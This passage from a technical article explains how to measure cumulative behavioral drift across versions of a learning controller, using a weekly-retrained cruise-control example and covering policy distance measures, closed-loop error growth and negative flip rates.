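# Measuring Behavioral Change Across Successive Versions of a Learning Controller

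## How can many small approved updates add up to a large change?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system by measuring it and computing what to do next. A thermostat, for example, reads the room temperature and turns the heating on or off. Engineers call the measured condition of the system its *state* and the controller's output its *action*. Each action changes the state, and the controller measures the new state to compute the next action. This cycle is called the *feedback loop*, and in a car it repeats many times a second.

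A controller's *policy* is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over several actions. In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the policy and it stays as written. A *learning controller* is software whose policy changes by learning from data. The notation here is slightly simplified from *Fast Non-Episodic Adaptive Tuning of Robot Controllers with Online Policy Optimization* (Preiss, Xie and colleagues, 2025). At time step $t$, the controller reads the state $x_t$ and outputs the action $u_t = \pi(x_t, \theta_t)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta_t$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The physical system then moves to a new state $x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t)$, where $g$ describes how the machine responds, for instance how quickly a car of a given weight slows when the brakes go on. Learning changes $\theta$. Each setting of $\theta$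 gives a fixed policy, and each fixed policy that goes into service is a *version*. An *update* replaces one version with the next.

Learned policies already run public infrastructure. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 controllers that set the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. The team trained them in a traffic simulator and launched them in March 2024. In six months the system made about 35 million decisions. The learned policies set the limits up to 98% of the time, and fixed safety guards overrode them the rest of the time.

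### Controllers with versions and controllers without

A learning controller has distinct versions when its developers retrain it offline and release the result in steps, as many do. The robotaxi company Waymo (2023) described its software updates as coming out "like clockwork", each one tested before it reached the whole fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls this kind of system "learned AI". Such a system stays static while it operates, and every new version goes through safety assurance before use. "Learning AI" keeps changing while it operates. Nobody can qualify each version, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the agency still regards as a research topic.

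The FDA, which regulates medical devices, made a similar distinction in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A "locked" algorithm gives the same result every time for the same input, while an adaptive one may give different results for that input before and after a change.

The algorithm that Preiss and colleagues tested adjusts the parameters of a small quadrotor's controller at every time step during flight, so the controller is never locked. Each step produces a new policy, and there is no reason to treat one policy rather than its neighbors as the version in service. An engineer who wants to compare behavior before and after has to copy the parameters at chosen moments, switch off learning in the copies, and treat each copy as a version. If the engineer makes the copies a week apart,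 a policy that changes and then changes back between them will look as if it had never changed.

Some designs learn both during driving and through later retraining. *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes a cruise control built in a project of the University of California, Riverside and Toyota. The system stores the driver's preferred following distance at each speed in a table. It treats pressing the accelerator as a request for a shorter gap and braking as a request for a longer one, and it updates the table immediately. After the trip, it sends records of these overrides to a server, which retrains the underlying model. A snapshot of this system is easy to take because it only requires copying the table.

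### A vehicle-following controller, updated every week

A controller of roughly this kind will serve as a running example. Its main setting is the *time gap*, which *CAN Coach* (2021) defines as the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the follower's own speed. This is how long the follower would take to hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle stopped instantly and the follower kept its speed. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reports that human drivers keep a time gap of between 1 and 2 seconds. The ISO 15622 standard for adaptive cruise control gives a range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

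Suppose a manufacturer wins approval for a learning controller that keeps a 2.0-second gap, which is 58 meters at 29 meters per second (65 mph). A safety team has reviewed this first version, version 0, in full and keeps a stored copy as the *reference version*. Every week the manufacturer retrains the controller on driving records from its fleet and releases a new version. If drivers who find the gap too long press the accelerator more often than nervous drivers brake, a learning process like the one Zhao and colleagues built would tend to shorten the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap shrinks by 0.02 seconds a week.

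The team approves a new version if its following gap on a set of test drives is within 0.05 seconds of the gap kept by the version it replaces. This is an *adjacent comparison*. Version 1 keeps 1.98 seconds, which at highway speed brings the car 58 centimeters closer to the one ahead, and the team approves it. Version 2 keeps 1.96 seconds, and the team compares it with 1.98. In week 25, the reviewer compares 1.50 with 1.52. By week 50, after a series of approved updates, the controller keeps 1.0 second, and the car follows at 29 meters instead of the original 58.

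All fifty approvals were correct under the rule, but nobody approved halving the gap because nobody ever compared 1.0 second with 2.0. A fixed limit would not have helped unless it was set tightly, since 1.0 second lies inside the ISO range. Zhao and colleagues built minimum and maximum gaps into their system, which guards well against absurd values but still allows the gap to drift between those bounds.

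An *anchored comparison* compares each new version with the reference version. With the same tolerance of 0.05 seconds, it would have stopped the sequence at version 3, whose gap of 1.94 seconds is 0.06 short of the original. But it can miss a change between consecutive versions that exceeds the tolerance. If one week's version keeps a gap of 1.96 seconds and the next keeps 2.04, each is only 0.04 from the reference, although the gap has grown by 0.08. An adjacent comparison would catch that change, so there is a good case for running both.

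Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this problem in AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools, where a run of local improvements can hide a decline from an earlier baseline. Under Lonkar's rule, a proposed change must beat the current configuration on at least one main objective and stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference on every capability the operator has chosen to protect. The framework is statistical, and Lonkar has tried it out in simulation but not yet on a working agent. In medicine, this problem is called bio-creep, and it can arise over a chain of approvals when each new product is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one.

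The example is simpler than real life because all its updates change behavior in the same direction. When updates partly cancel each other, the total change grows more slowly.

### Behavior, performance and environment

The shrinking gap is a change in *behavior* because the new version takes a different action in the same state. *Performance* is a score calculated from results such as collisions, fuel use or driver overrides. The *environment* is everything outside the controller, including the weather, the traffic and the habits of other drivers. Any one of these can change while another stays the same, so a monitoring program that tracks only one will produce misleading results.

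Even if the manufacturer froze version 12 from July to January, changes in the environment would alter its record, because winter roads and holiday traffic produce different states. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses the standard terms *data drift* for a change in the inputs a system receives, such as more days of snow, and *concept drift* for a change in the relation between inputs and the right output. For example, if newer cars brake harder than older ones, the same distance and speed call for an earlier response from the car behind. The FAA would handle such changes through the in-service safety program it already uses for conventional systems.

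In a feedback loop, a controller's behavior also affects the situations it encounters. A car that follows closely leaves less room for others to cut in, so version 50 probably meets fewer cut-ins than version 0 did. Road records for the two versions then reflect differences in both policy and situations. To isolate the change in behavior, an engineer has to test both versions on the same states.

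Managers usually watch performance, which can stay level while behavior changes a lot. Suppose the manufacturer's main measure is driver overrides. Zhao and colleagues treat a drop in overrides, up to 62.8% in their driving-simulator experiments, as their system's main success. If the controller shortened the following gap to suit impatient drivers, overrides would stay level or fall. The collision count may not change either until a vehicle ahead brakes so hard that the car needs the 29 meters it has lost.

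A score for a single car can also leave out its effect on the cars behind it. Korbmacher and colleagues review experiments in which short time-gap settings made strings of vehicles unstable, so a small change in speed grew from one car to the next. In one test with eight cars on commercial cruise control, a 6 mph change in speed grew to 19 mph by the end of the line.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured the same effect directly in programs that learn to play Atari video games. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing and play in Pong was arguably already optimal, each update still switched the program's preferred action in about 5% of states. The researchers call these changes *churn* because they bring no improvement and may later reverse. When more than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it takes to change the preferred action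 in 10% of states, their median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

The 5% figure may not carry over to a car, because an update in that study is a single small adjustment during training, while a weekly release would bundle a great many of them. Churn that reverses also doesn't necessarily take the policy far from where it began. Even so, a flat score is very weak evidence that a car's policy is unchanged, and experts' intuitions about policy change can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

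Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found something similar in finished updates to language models. They trained one model on medical material and then tested it on multiple-choice questions from outside medicine, where its answers were supposed to stay the same. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong, and accuracy reflects only the difference. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Across the medical and legal updates of their two main models, 7–13% of answers outside the intended subject switched between right and wrong, while net accuracy on those questions moved by at most 1.3 points. These rates are for language models, but gains and losses can cancel in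 the same way in any average, including a controller's.

### Why change is not in itself a fault

A learning controller is supposed to change. The FDA's paper counts the ability to improve from real-world use among the greatest benefits of such software. Usama and Qadir similarly argue that a useful update is meant to alter some decisions, so a test that demands near-total agreement with the old version would reject it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes. This statistic is meant to make silent changes visible, so a value above zero is a reason to inspect the requests on which the versions differ, not a failure.

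Even halving the gap might be a good decision. Korbmacher and colleagues cite one early simulation estimate that traffic flow improves by 13% when 40% of vehicles use adaptive cruise control with a target gap of 1 second. A manufacturer could consider that figure and the braking data and choose 1.0 second on purpose.

Waymo made a deliberate change of this sort to its cars. They used to be deferential and would reliably give way at a four-way stop, the reporter Katherine Bindley said in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). The company then made them "confidently assertive", reasoning that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. It also said that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. Waymo therefore knew the direction of the change and had a reason for it, but outsiders knew less. SFist's *It's Not Your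 Imagination* (2025) placed the shift somewhere in "recent weeks or months" and said that its full extent was unknown.

The important question is therefore whether anyone saw the total change and accepted it. Every document can be in order without anyone having done so. *Silent Updates* (2026), on AI models that developers change after release, points out that the model named in compliance paperwork may not be the one in service. In the running example, the certificate would still describe a car that follows at 2.0 seconds.

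A second manufacturer might openly propose a 1.0-second gap, test it against the original 2.0 seconds, and have its safety team approve the full change. Its cars would drive exactly like the first manufacturer's cars in week 50 and carry the same risk. But if a regulator asked who had judged 1.0 second to be safe, and on what evidence, only the second manufacturer could answer, because each of the first manufacturer's fifty approvals covered a change of just 0.02 seconds.

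## How is the difference between two controllers measured?

In the running example, a single number, the time gap, describes each version, so a reviewer can measure the change from version 0 to version 50 by subtraction. Most learning controllers have no such number. A new version may brake later in rain, take curves differently and otherwise drive as before. To measure that change, an engineer has to decide what to compare (single decisions, whole drives or final outcomes), in which states to compare it, and how to combine thousands of comparisons into one number. These choices can change that number by several orders of magnitude.

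### Distance between parameters

The manufacturer stores each version as a file of parameters, so the easiest measure to compute is the distance between two files, though it is a poor guide to how differently the two controllers behave. To calculate it, the engineer subtracts each parameter from its counterpart, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root.

Suppose a controller multiplies two parameters to get its braking strength. The settings (2, 3) and (3, 2) both give 6, so the two versions behave identically although the distance between their parameters is 1.4. Changing (100, 0.01) to (100, 0.02) doubles the braking strength, but the distance is only 0.01.

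Neural networks have this ambiguity on a large scale. *Perspective* (2017), an article on energy landscapes in machine learning, points out that swapping two units within a layer leaves a network's output unchanged but alters its distance from any other network. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that an agent can even have a non-zero distance from itself under such a measure.

A version retrained from its predecessor is unlikely to have swapped any units, but parameter distance can still be a poor guide to behavioral change. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked changes in parameters and outputs during training. From one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, the two were negatively correlated for most of the run, meaning that larger parameter changes tended to accompany smaller output changes. From one small batch of data to the next, the correlation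 was positive late in training. An engineer therefore can't convert one kind of distance into the other without testing the behavior. Parameter distance is fully reliable only at zero, because two identical files running in identical software give the same policy.

### Distance between decisions

The simplest behavioral measure is the *disagreement rate*, the share of states in which two policies choose different actions:

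$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_i)\neq\pi'(x_i)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the test states, and the bracket equals 1 where the actions differ and 0 where they match. If a controller can only brake, coast or accelerate, and two versions choose different actions in 300 of 10,000 states, the rate is 3%.

Some policies give probabilities instead of a single action. Suppose that in a certain state the old version coasts with probability 70%, brakes gently with 20% and brakes hard with 10%, while the new version has 60%, 30% and 10%. The *total variation distance* is the amount of probability that has moved from one action to another:

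$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{u}\left|\pi(u\mid x)-\pi'(u\mid x)\right|$$

In this state it is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0, which is 0.1. This also means that if an engineer runs both versions on the same random numbers, paired up as well as possible, the two versions will choose different actions 10% of the time. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a paper on training policies in limited steps, relies on this second meaning in its proofs.

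Schaul and colleagues average this distance over a state distribution $d$, which sets how much each state counts:

$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d}\left[W(\pi,\pi'\mid x)\right]$$

For policies that always choose a single action, $W$ is either 0 or 1 in each state, so its average is the disagreement rate. Their churn figures are averages of this kind.

Total variation treats all moved probability alike. A third version that coasts 60% of the time, brakes gently 20% and brakes hard 20% is also 0.1 away from the old one, although it brakes hard twice as often. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is sensitive to such relative changes:

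$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi'\mid x)=\sum_u \pi(u\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(u\mid x)}{\pi'(u\mid x)}$$

The divergence is 0.027 for the version with more gentle braking and 0.039 for the version with more hard braking. The order of the two policies matters. If a new version never brakes hard in this state and instead coasts 75% of the time and brakes gently 25%, the divergence from old to new is infinite, because the old version sometimes took an action that the new one never takes. The divergence from new to old is only 0.11. An engineer who worries that the new version has lost some reactions should put the old version first.

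Pinsker's inequality links the two measures, and *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) applies it to averages over states: $\overline{W}\le\sqrt{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. An average KL divergence of 0.01 therefore means that the average total variation is at most about 7%. *HyperMARL* (2024), a method for training several agents at once, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but is always finite and doesn't depend on the order of the two controllers.

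Disagreement and total variation work poorly for a continuous action such as braking force because they ignore how far apart two commands are. Suppose the vehicle-following controller commands 0.05 m/s² of acceleration for every meter by which the gap exceeds its target. At 29 meters per second and 58 meters behind the next car, version 0 commands no acceleration. Version 1 has a target of 57.42 meters and commands 0.029 m/s², which no passenger would notice. Version 50 has a target of 29 meters and commands 1.45 m/s². Both disagree with version 0, so each has a total variation of 1 from it. Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, show that total variation reaches this value whenever two policies output exact commands that differ at all.

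Their remedy is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance by which one has to shift the actions of one policy to turn them into the actions of the other, using the cheapest way of pairing them:

$$D_{\mathrm{Was}}(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\min_{\text{pairings}}\ \mathbb{E}\left|u-u'\right|$$

The Wasserstein distance between two exact commands is the difference between them, here 0.029 and 1.45 m/s². Maran and colleagues also compare bell-shaped distributions whose centers lie 1 apart. The total variation is 0.38 when the distributions are wide and close to 1 when they are narrow, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 in both cases. KL divergence depends even more on the width. If both versions add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² to their commands, the KL divergence between versions 0 and 1 is 0.04. With noise of 0.01 m/s², it rises to 4.2, although the cars drive almost identically.

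The Wasserstein distance requires someone to decide how far apart two actions are. This is easy for braking force. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which programs reconstruct hidden game-playing policies, grades mismatches by degree for quantities such as poker raises, but it scores any wrong direction in a snake game as wrong because "left" cannot defensibly be called almost "up". A car has both steering and brakes, so an engineer must also choose how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking. The test record should include that choice, since changing it changes the distance.

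### Which states count

An average over states depends on $d$ as much as on the formula. For example, one update to the vehicle-following controller, version A, might command 0.02 m/s² more acceleration than the reference in every state. Another, version B, might match the reference except in emergencies, where it brakes 4 m/s² less than it should. Emergencies make up one in 10,000 recorded states.

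Correct measurements can rank changes A and B differently depending on the test set. Over normal operation, the average difference is 0.02 m/s² for A and 0.0004 m/s² for B, so A looks 50 times larger. On a test set containing only emergencies, A still differs by 0.02 m/s², but B differs by 4 m/s² and looks 200 times larger than A. The disagreement rate for B is 0.01% on the first set and 100% on the second.

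Collecting more data from ordinary roads is a slow way to capture emergencies, since a random sample of 1,000 states would contain none about nine times out of ten. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the persistent difficulty of proving such cars safe to the rarity of safety-critical events and the enormous number of ways in which a traffic situation can vary. Both problems also apply to comparisons between versions, so an engineer who wants to know about emergencies has to put them into the test set deliberately.

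The comparison also requires choosing which states to use. Schaul and colleagues mention several reasonable choices, including the states met during training, those that a fixed policy visits, and all states equally. Version 50 spends its time 29 meters behind another car at highway speed, and records from version 0 contain few such moments. Records from version 50, in turn, contain few of the situations where version 0 spends its time. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) compares policies from repeated training runs and averages over the states that all these policies visit. *RevengeBench* takes its states from the original policy, so that a copy cannot earn a good score by steering toward situations where the right action is obvious.

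Pooling states from both versions gives the broadest coverage for a single comparison. It is less suitable for a long series because the pool changes with every version. Hussing and colleagues warn that results measured on different state distributions may not be comparable. If the distance from version 0 rises from 0.10 one week to 0.12 the next, a fixed set of states lets the engineer rule out a change in the sample as the cause.

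### Averages, worst cases and weights

An engineer can summarize the differences across states with an average or in other ways. The table shows five summaries of the differences between versions A and B over normal operation, in m/s². The weighted average gives each emergency the same weight as 1,000 ordinary states.

| Summary | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 99th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
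| Average of the largest 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Hazard-weighted average | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 4 |

Even the 99th percentile of the differences is zero for version B, because 99.99% of states show no change. The average of the largest 1% of differences is above zero, but it is only 0.04 m/s², because it combines the few states that differ by 4 m/s² with many that show no change.

The maximum reveals the change in version B if the sample includes an emergency. But one corrupted sensor reading can produce a huge difference that no real car would show, and the maximum over tested states is only a lower limit on the maximum over all states. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* calls for a limit on the largest KL divergence in any state, but the researchers limited the average instead because the maximum was too hard to estimate and optimize. On the one task where they could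 try both, limiting the maximum made learning somewhat slower, and the two limits had similar effects. That experiment tested learning speed, so it doesn't justify relying on the average in a safety review.

Hussing and colleagues faced the same fragility when they summarized disagreement between two estimates of an action's value. They used an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives extra weight to the values above it. Large differences raise it, but a single extreme one doesn't determine it.

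A hazard-weighted average multiplies the difference in each state by a weight $h(x)$ for how dangerous an error would be there:

$$D_h=\frac{\sum_i h(x_i)\,D(x_i)}{\sum_i h(x_i)}$$

The difficulty lies in choosing $h$. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, estimate it from the consequences of small errors. They train an adversary that nudges a robot's actions within a fixed limit $\epsilon$ and tries to make the task fail. The score of a state is the damage that the worst permitted nudge does:

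$$C_\epsilon(x)=\max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon}\ \bar{Q}(x,u+\delta)-\bar{Q}(x,u)$$

In this formula, $u$ is the expert's action, and $\bar{Q}$ is higher when failure is more likely. In a task where a robot arm picks up a hammer, the score rose while the gripper was lining up over the handle, before it touched anything. Simpler indicators did not single out this moment. The distance to the hammer stayed flat after the grasp, and movement size jumped at every change of phase, whether or not the moment was critical.

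The team used these scores to choose and weight training data for robot arms. An auditor could use them as $h$ for a car, but would have to keep them fixed from one version to the next. The adversary trains against a particular policy, so recomputing the scores each week would change the measure as well as the controller.

### How differences grow in a closed loop

All the measures so far are *open-loop*, meaning they compare two policies on recorded states that neither can influence. In *closed-loop* testing, a policy's actions determine the next state, so one small difference can lead to others.

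For policies that choose among separate actions, there is a simple limit on how quickly this happens. Start both versions in the same state and give them the same random numbers and the same traffic. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same states. If they differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the chance that they have agreed through all of the first $T$ steps is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. The chance that their trajectories have separated is therefore at most

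$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, the limit is 9.5% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in under two minutes. The argument comes from the appendix of *Trust Region Policy Optimization*.

The condition "in every state" is strict. If 0.1% is only the average disagreement over the reference version's own drives, the limit weakens to $T\varepsilon$, which reaches 100% after 1,000 steps and so guarantees nothing. Separation may also be harmless. Two cars that change lanes a second apart have separated in this sense, even if they soon drive side by side.

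With continuous commands, the versions usually separate at the first step, so the important measurement is how far apart they get. The same difference in decisions can be trivial or disastrous, depending on the feedback loop. In a toy model, the new version adds a small deviation $\delta$ at each step, and the loop multiplies the existing deviation by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the loop corrects 10% of the existing deviation at each step, and the total never exceeds $10\delta$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the total reaches $100\delta$ after 100 steps. If $\lambda$ is 1.05, it reaches about $2{,}600\delta$ in the same number of steps.

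A controller's errors on recorded states can greatly understate its errors in operation, even when the machine is stable by nature. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study a learner that copies an expert controller from recordings. The system dampens disturbances both on its own and under the expert's control. They prove that in some tasks, any smooth, deterministic copy makes errors in operation that exceed its errors on the recorded states by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In these tasks, the recordings fit two possible systems, and a response that stabilizes one destabilizes the other.

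In their simulation of such a task, sending random commands or no commands at all caused larger errors than the learned policies at first. But those errors did not build up, and in the end both approaches did better than every learned policy. The initial size of the error mattered less than how the policy reacted once it was off course, and recordings of an expert who stays on course contain little information about how to react after leaving it.

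The researchers constructed this worst case on purpose. They also show that plain copying works well when the expert's recordings are varied enough, and earlier theory puts a much milder limit on the growth for separate actions. A manufacturer also has an advantage over their learner, because it can usually run the old version in a simulator instead of relying on old recordings. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates the error on the expert's states from the error along the learned policy's own trajectory, and a comparison of versions still needs both measurements for the same reason.

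### Distance between trajectories

A closed-loop comparison starts both versions in the same situation, lets each drive, and compares the two records. The result depends on which signal is compared. On a steady highway, version 0 follows at 58 meters and version 50 at 29, but both command zero acceleration, so their action logs are identical. The difference appears in the distance to the vehicle ahead, or in their actions when both receive the same state, as in the earlier example.

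The most direct measure averages the distance between the two records at each moment:

$$D_{\mathrm{traj}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|x_t-x'_t\right\|$$

The discrete Fréchet distance is one of three distances that *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) uses for driving scenarios. It takes a maximum where a related measure takes a sum, so a short but large deviation counts in full. For following distances on the steady highway, it is 29 meters.

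Differences in timing are harder to measure. Suppose two versions both brake at 4 m/s², but the new one starts half a second later. While both are braking, their speeds differ by 2 m/s. *Dynamic time warping* stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best match between two records, and by that measure the two speed curves are nearly identical. Yet if both cars start at 29 m/s, the one that brakes later travels 14.5 meters farther before it stops.

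*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses time warping to match test runs that should be alike because the vehicle ahead did the same thing. Time warping suits that task because shifts in timing are a nuisance there, but such a shift may be the most important finding when comparing braking behavior.

Engineers who test whether a system conforms to its model need to tolerate small delays without ignoring large ones. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) sets two tolerances, $\tau$ for time and $\varepsilon$ for value, so an engineer can state how much delay is acceptable. Two records are close if every value in one is within $\varepsilon$ of a value in the other that occurs at most $\tau$ seconds earlier or later. The late braker matches the reference exactly when $\tau$ is 0.5 seconds, but the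 speeds differ by up to 1.6 m/s when $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds.

Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, use a distance that counts mismatches in both value and timing. They prove that if two records are close and one satisfies a requirement on values and timing, the other satisfies a slightly relaxed version of it, a guarantee that most distances lack. For example, if the reference never comes within 10 meters of the vehicle ahead, and the distance between the records is 1 meter, the new version never comes within 9 meters. A reviewer can therefore choose the tolerance from a safety requirement instead of picking a round number.

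### Differences in outcomes

The last step outward is to ignore how each version drove and ask whether it passed. A comparison of total pass rates is not enough, as the language-model updates of Usama and Qadir showed, so the engineer compares results case by case. A *negative flip* is a case that the old version handled and the new one fails. With $y_i$ for the correct result in case $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ for what each version produced, the negative flip rate is

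$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\right]$$

Suppose the old controller fails 20 of 1,000 scenarios, and the new one fixes 15 of those but fails 10 that the old one passed. Failures drop from 20 to 15, and the negative flip rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides this rate by the new version's error rate, which gives 67% here. Two thirds of the new controller's failures would not have happened without the update.

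The measure comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same network twice on the same images, varying only the random starting values. Both copies reached 78.3% accuracy, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the flips split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce new errors, called negative flips, on 5.2% of the images and correct old errors on as many. Replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced 3% negative flips.

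Yan and colleagues then tried to prevent the flips. In an experiment with smaller networks, ordinary retraining gave a negative flip rate of 6.44%. Adding a training penalty for departing from the old network cut the negative flip rate to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The penalty was stronger on images that the old network had classified correctly. Averaging the answers of many networks cut the negative flip rate to 1.70% but needed about 15 times as many parameters. Giving extra weight to images that the old network got right hardly helped.

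Their result for two equally accurate copies also gives the manufacturer a baseline. Hussing and colleagues describe the same problem for controllers, where training runs under identical conditions can produce visibly different behavior. If the manufacturer retrains from scratch each week, it could train one version twice on the same data and measure the distance between the results. A weekly change of about that size may come from chance rather than from anything the fleet has learned, although its safety consequences are the same either way.

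*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, such as a new kind of vehicle for a car to recognize. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes some methods that cap the negative flip rate at zero or a small constant during training, and others that keep the old model running and choose between the old and new answers for each input. Researchers now also measure the rate for new versions of language models.

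Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found that test results can flip because of the test itself. They ran 506 tests, each under four settings, on V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts how a video scene will continue, and changed only the scoring software. Fixing a scoring bug moved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and changed 11 results. A deliberate change to the scoring raised accuracy by 2.6 points and changed 214 results, of which 114 got worse and 100 got better.

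In 43 of the 114 cases, the majority verdict over the four settings stayed the same, so an ordinary count of flips would not have included them. Huo and colleagues conclude that the test software counts as part of the version. For a controller, this means an engineer who updates both the simulator and the policy between tests can't tell which update caused a flip.

Pass/fail results are also coarse. A car that used to stop 2 meters short of an obstacle and now stops 20 centimeters short passes both times, so the record should include the remaining distance to the obstacle as well as the result.

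### What a difference in decisions is worth

A distance between policies has no sign, so a following gap that grows from 2.0 to 2.1 seconds is as far from the reference as one that shrinks to 1.9 seconds. A small distance is also not good in itself. Hussing and colleagues note that a training method that always produced the same constant policy would meet their consistency criterion perfectly, even if that policy were useless, so they insist on pairing the criterion with a measure of performance.

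The *performance difference lemma* makes the connection between decisions and performance exact. Let $J$ be a policy's expected total score, in which a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(x,u)$ is what the score would gain or lose if the controller took action $u$ once in state $x$ and followed the old policy from then on. The lemma, as Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, state it, is

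$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,u)\sim d^{\pi'}}\left[A^{\pi}(x,u)\right]$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the *new* policy produces. The proof is short. An advantage is the reward for a step plus the change in expected future score, and when one adds these changes along a drive, all the terms in the middle cancel. What remains is the new policy's total score minus the old policy's.

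The lemma ranks versions A and B differently from the averages above. Suppose the controller earns 1 point per step without a collision and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a perfect score is 100. Version A acts differently in every state, but if its extra 0.02 m/s² never affects the risk of a collision, every advantage is zero and so is the change in score. Version B acts differently in one state in 10,000. If weak braking loses 50 points there, the total loss is 100 × 0.0001 × 50, or 0.5 points.

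The lemma averages over the states the new policy visits, so it also accounts for the feedback effect. If version B also followed more closely and met emergencies three times as often, it would lose 1.5 points from the same mistake.

That feature makes the lemma hard to use before release, because nobody yet knows which states the new version will visit. Sandhu and Parr call this a chicken-and-egg problem. The usual workaround is to average over the old policy's states and keep the update small. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves that the error of this approximation is at most $4\alpha^2\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state and $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and $\alpha$ at 1%, the error could still be about four times $A_{\max}$.

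In practice, updates are much larger than such guarantees permit. According to Sandhu and Parr, theory for one classic method allows a total variation of about 0.0025 per update when $\gamma$ is 0.99, while a recent algorithm, Muesli, allows up to 0.46. Two of the most widely used training methods keep the average KL divergence near 0.05, which is at least 20 times too large for a guarantee. These methods often work well anyway, so the guarantees are very pessimistic and can't be used to set the tolerance in an approval rule.

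Maran and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to derive a similar bound for continuous actions. The bound holds only if the expected score changes smoothly with the action, and they show that this condition often fails. In one of their examples, the steepest slope of the expected score is about 7.3 when $\gamma$ is 0.75 and has no limit when $\gamma$ is 0.9. When the slope has no limit, a small distance between two versions doesn't guarantee a small difference in performance.

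The sign of the difference in the lemma depends on the chosen score. Version 50 would probably score better than version 0 on driver overrides but worse on room for emergency braking.

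## How do differences accumulate over many updates?

By week 50, the manufacturer in the running example has stored 51 versions, numbered 0 to 50. *Displacement* is the distance between the reference version and the current version. *Path length* is the sum of the distances between each version and the next. Someone who walks ten steps forward and ten steps back has a path length of twenty steps and a displacement of zero.

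Write $\pi_i$ for version $i$ and $\mathrm{dist}$ for whichever distance between policies the engineer has chosen. After $n$ updates, the displacement $D_n$ and the path length $L_n$ are

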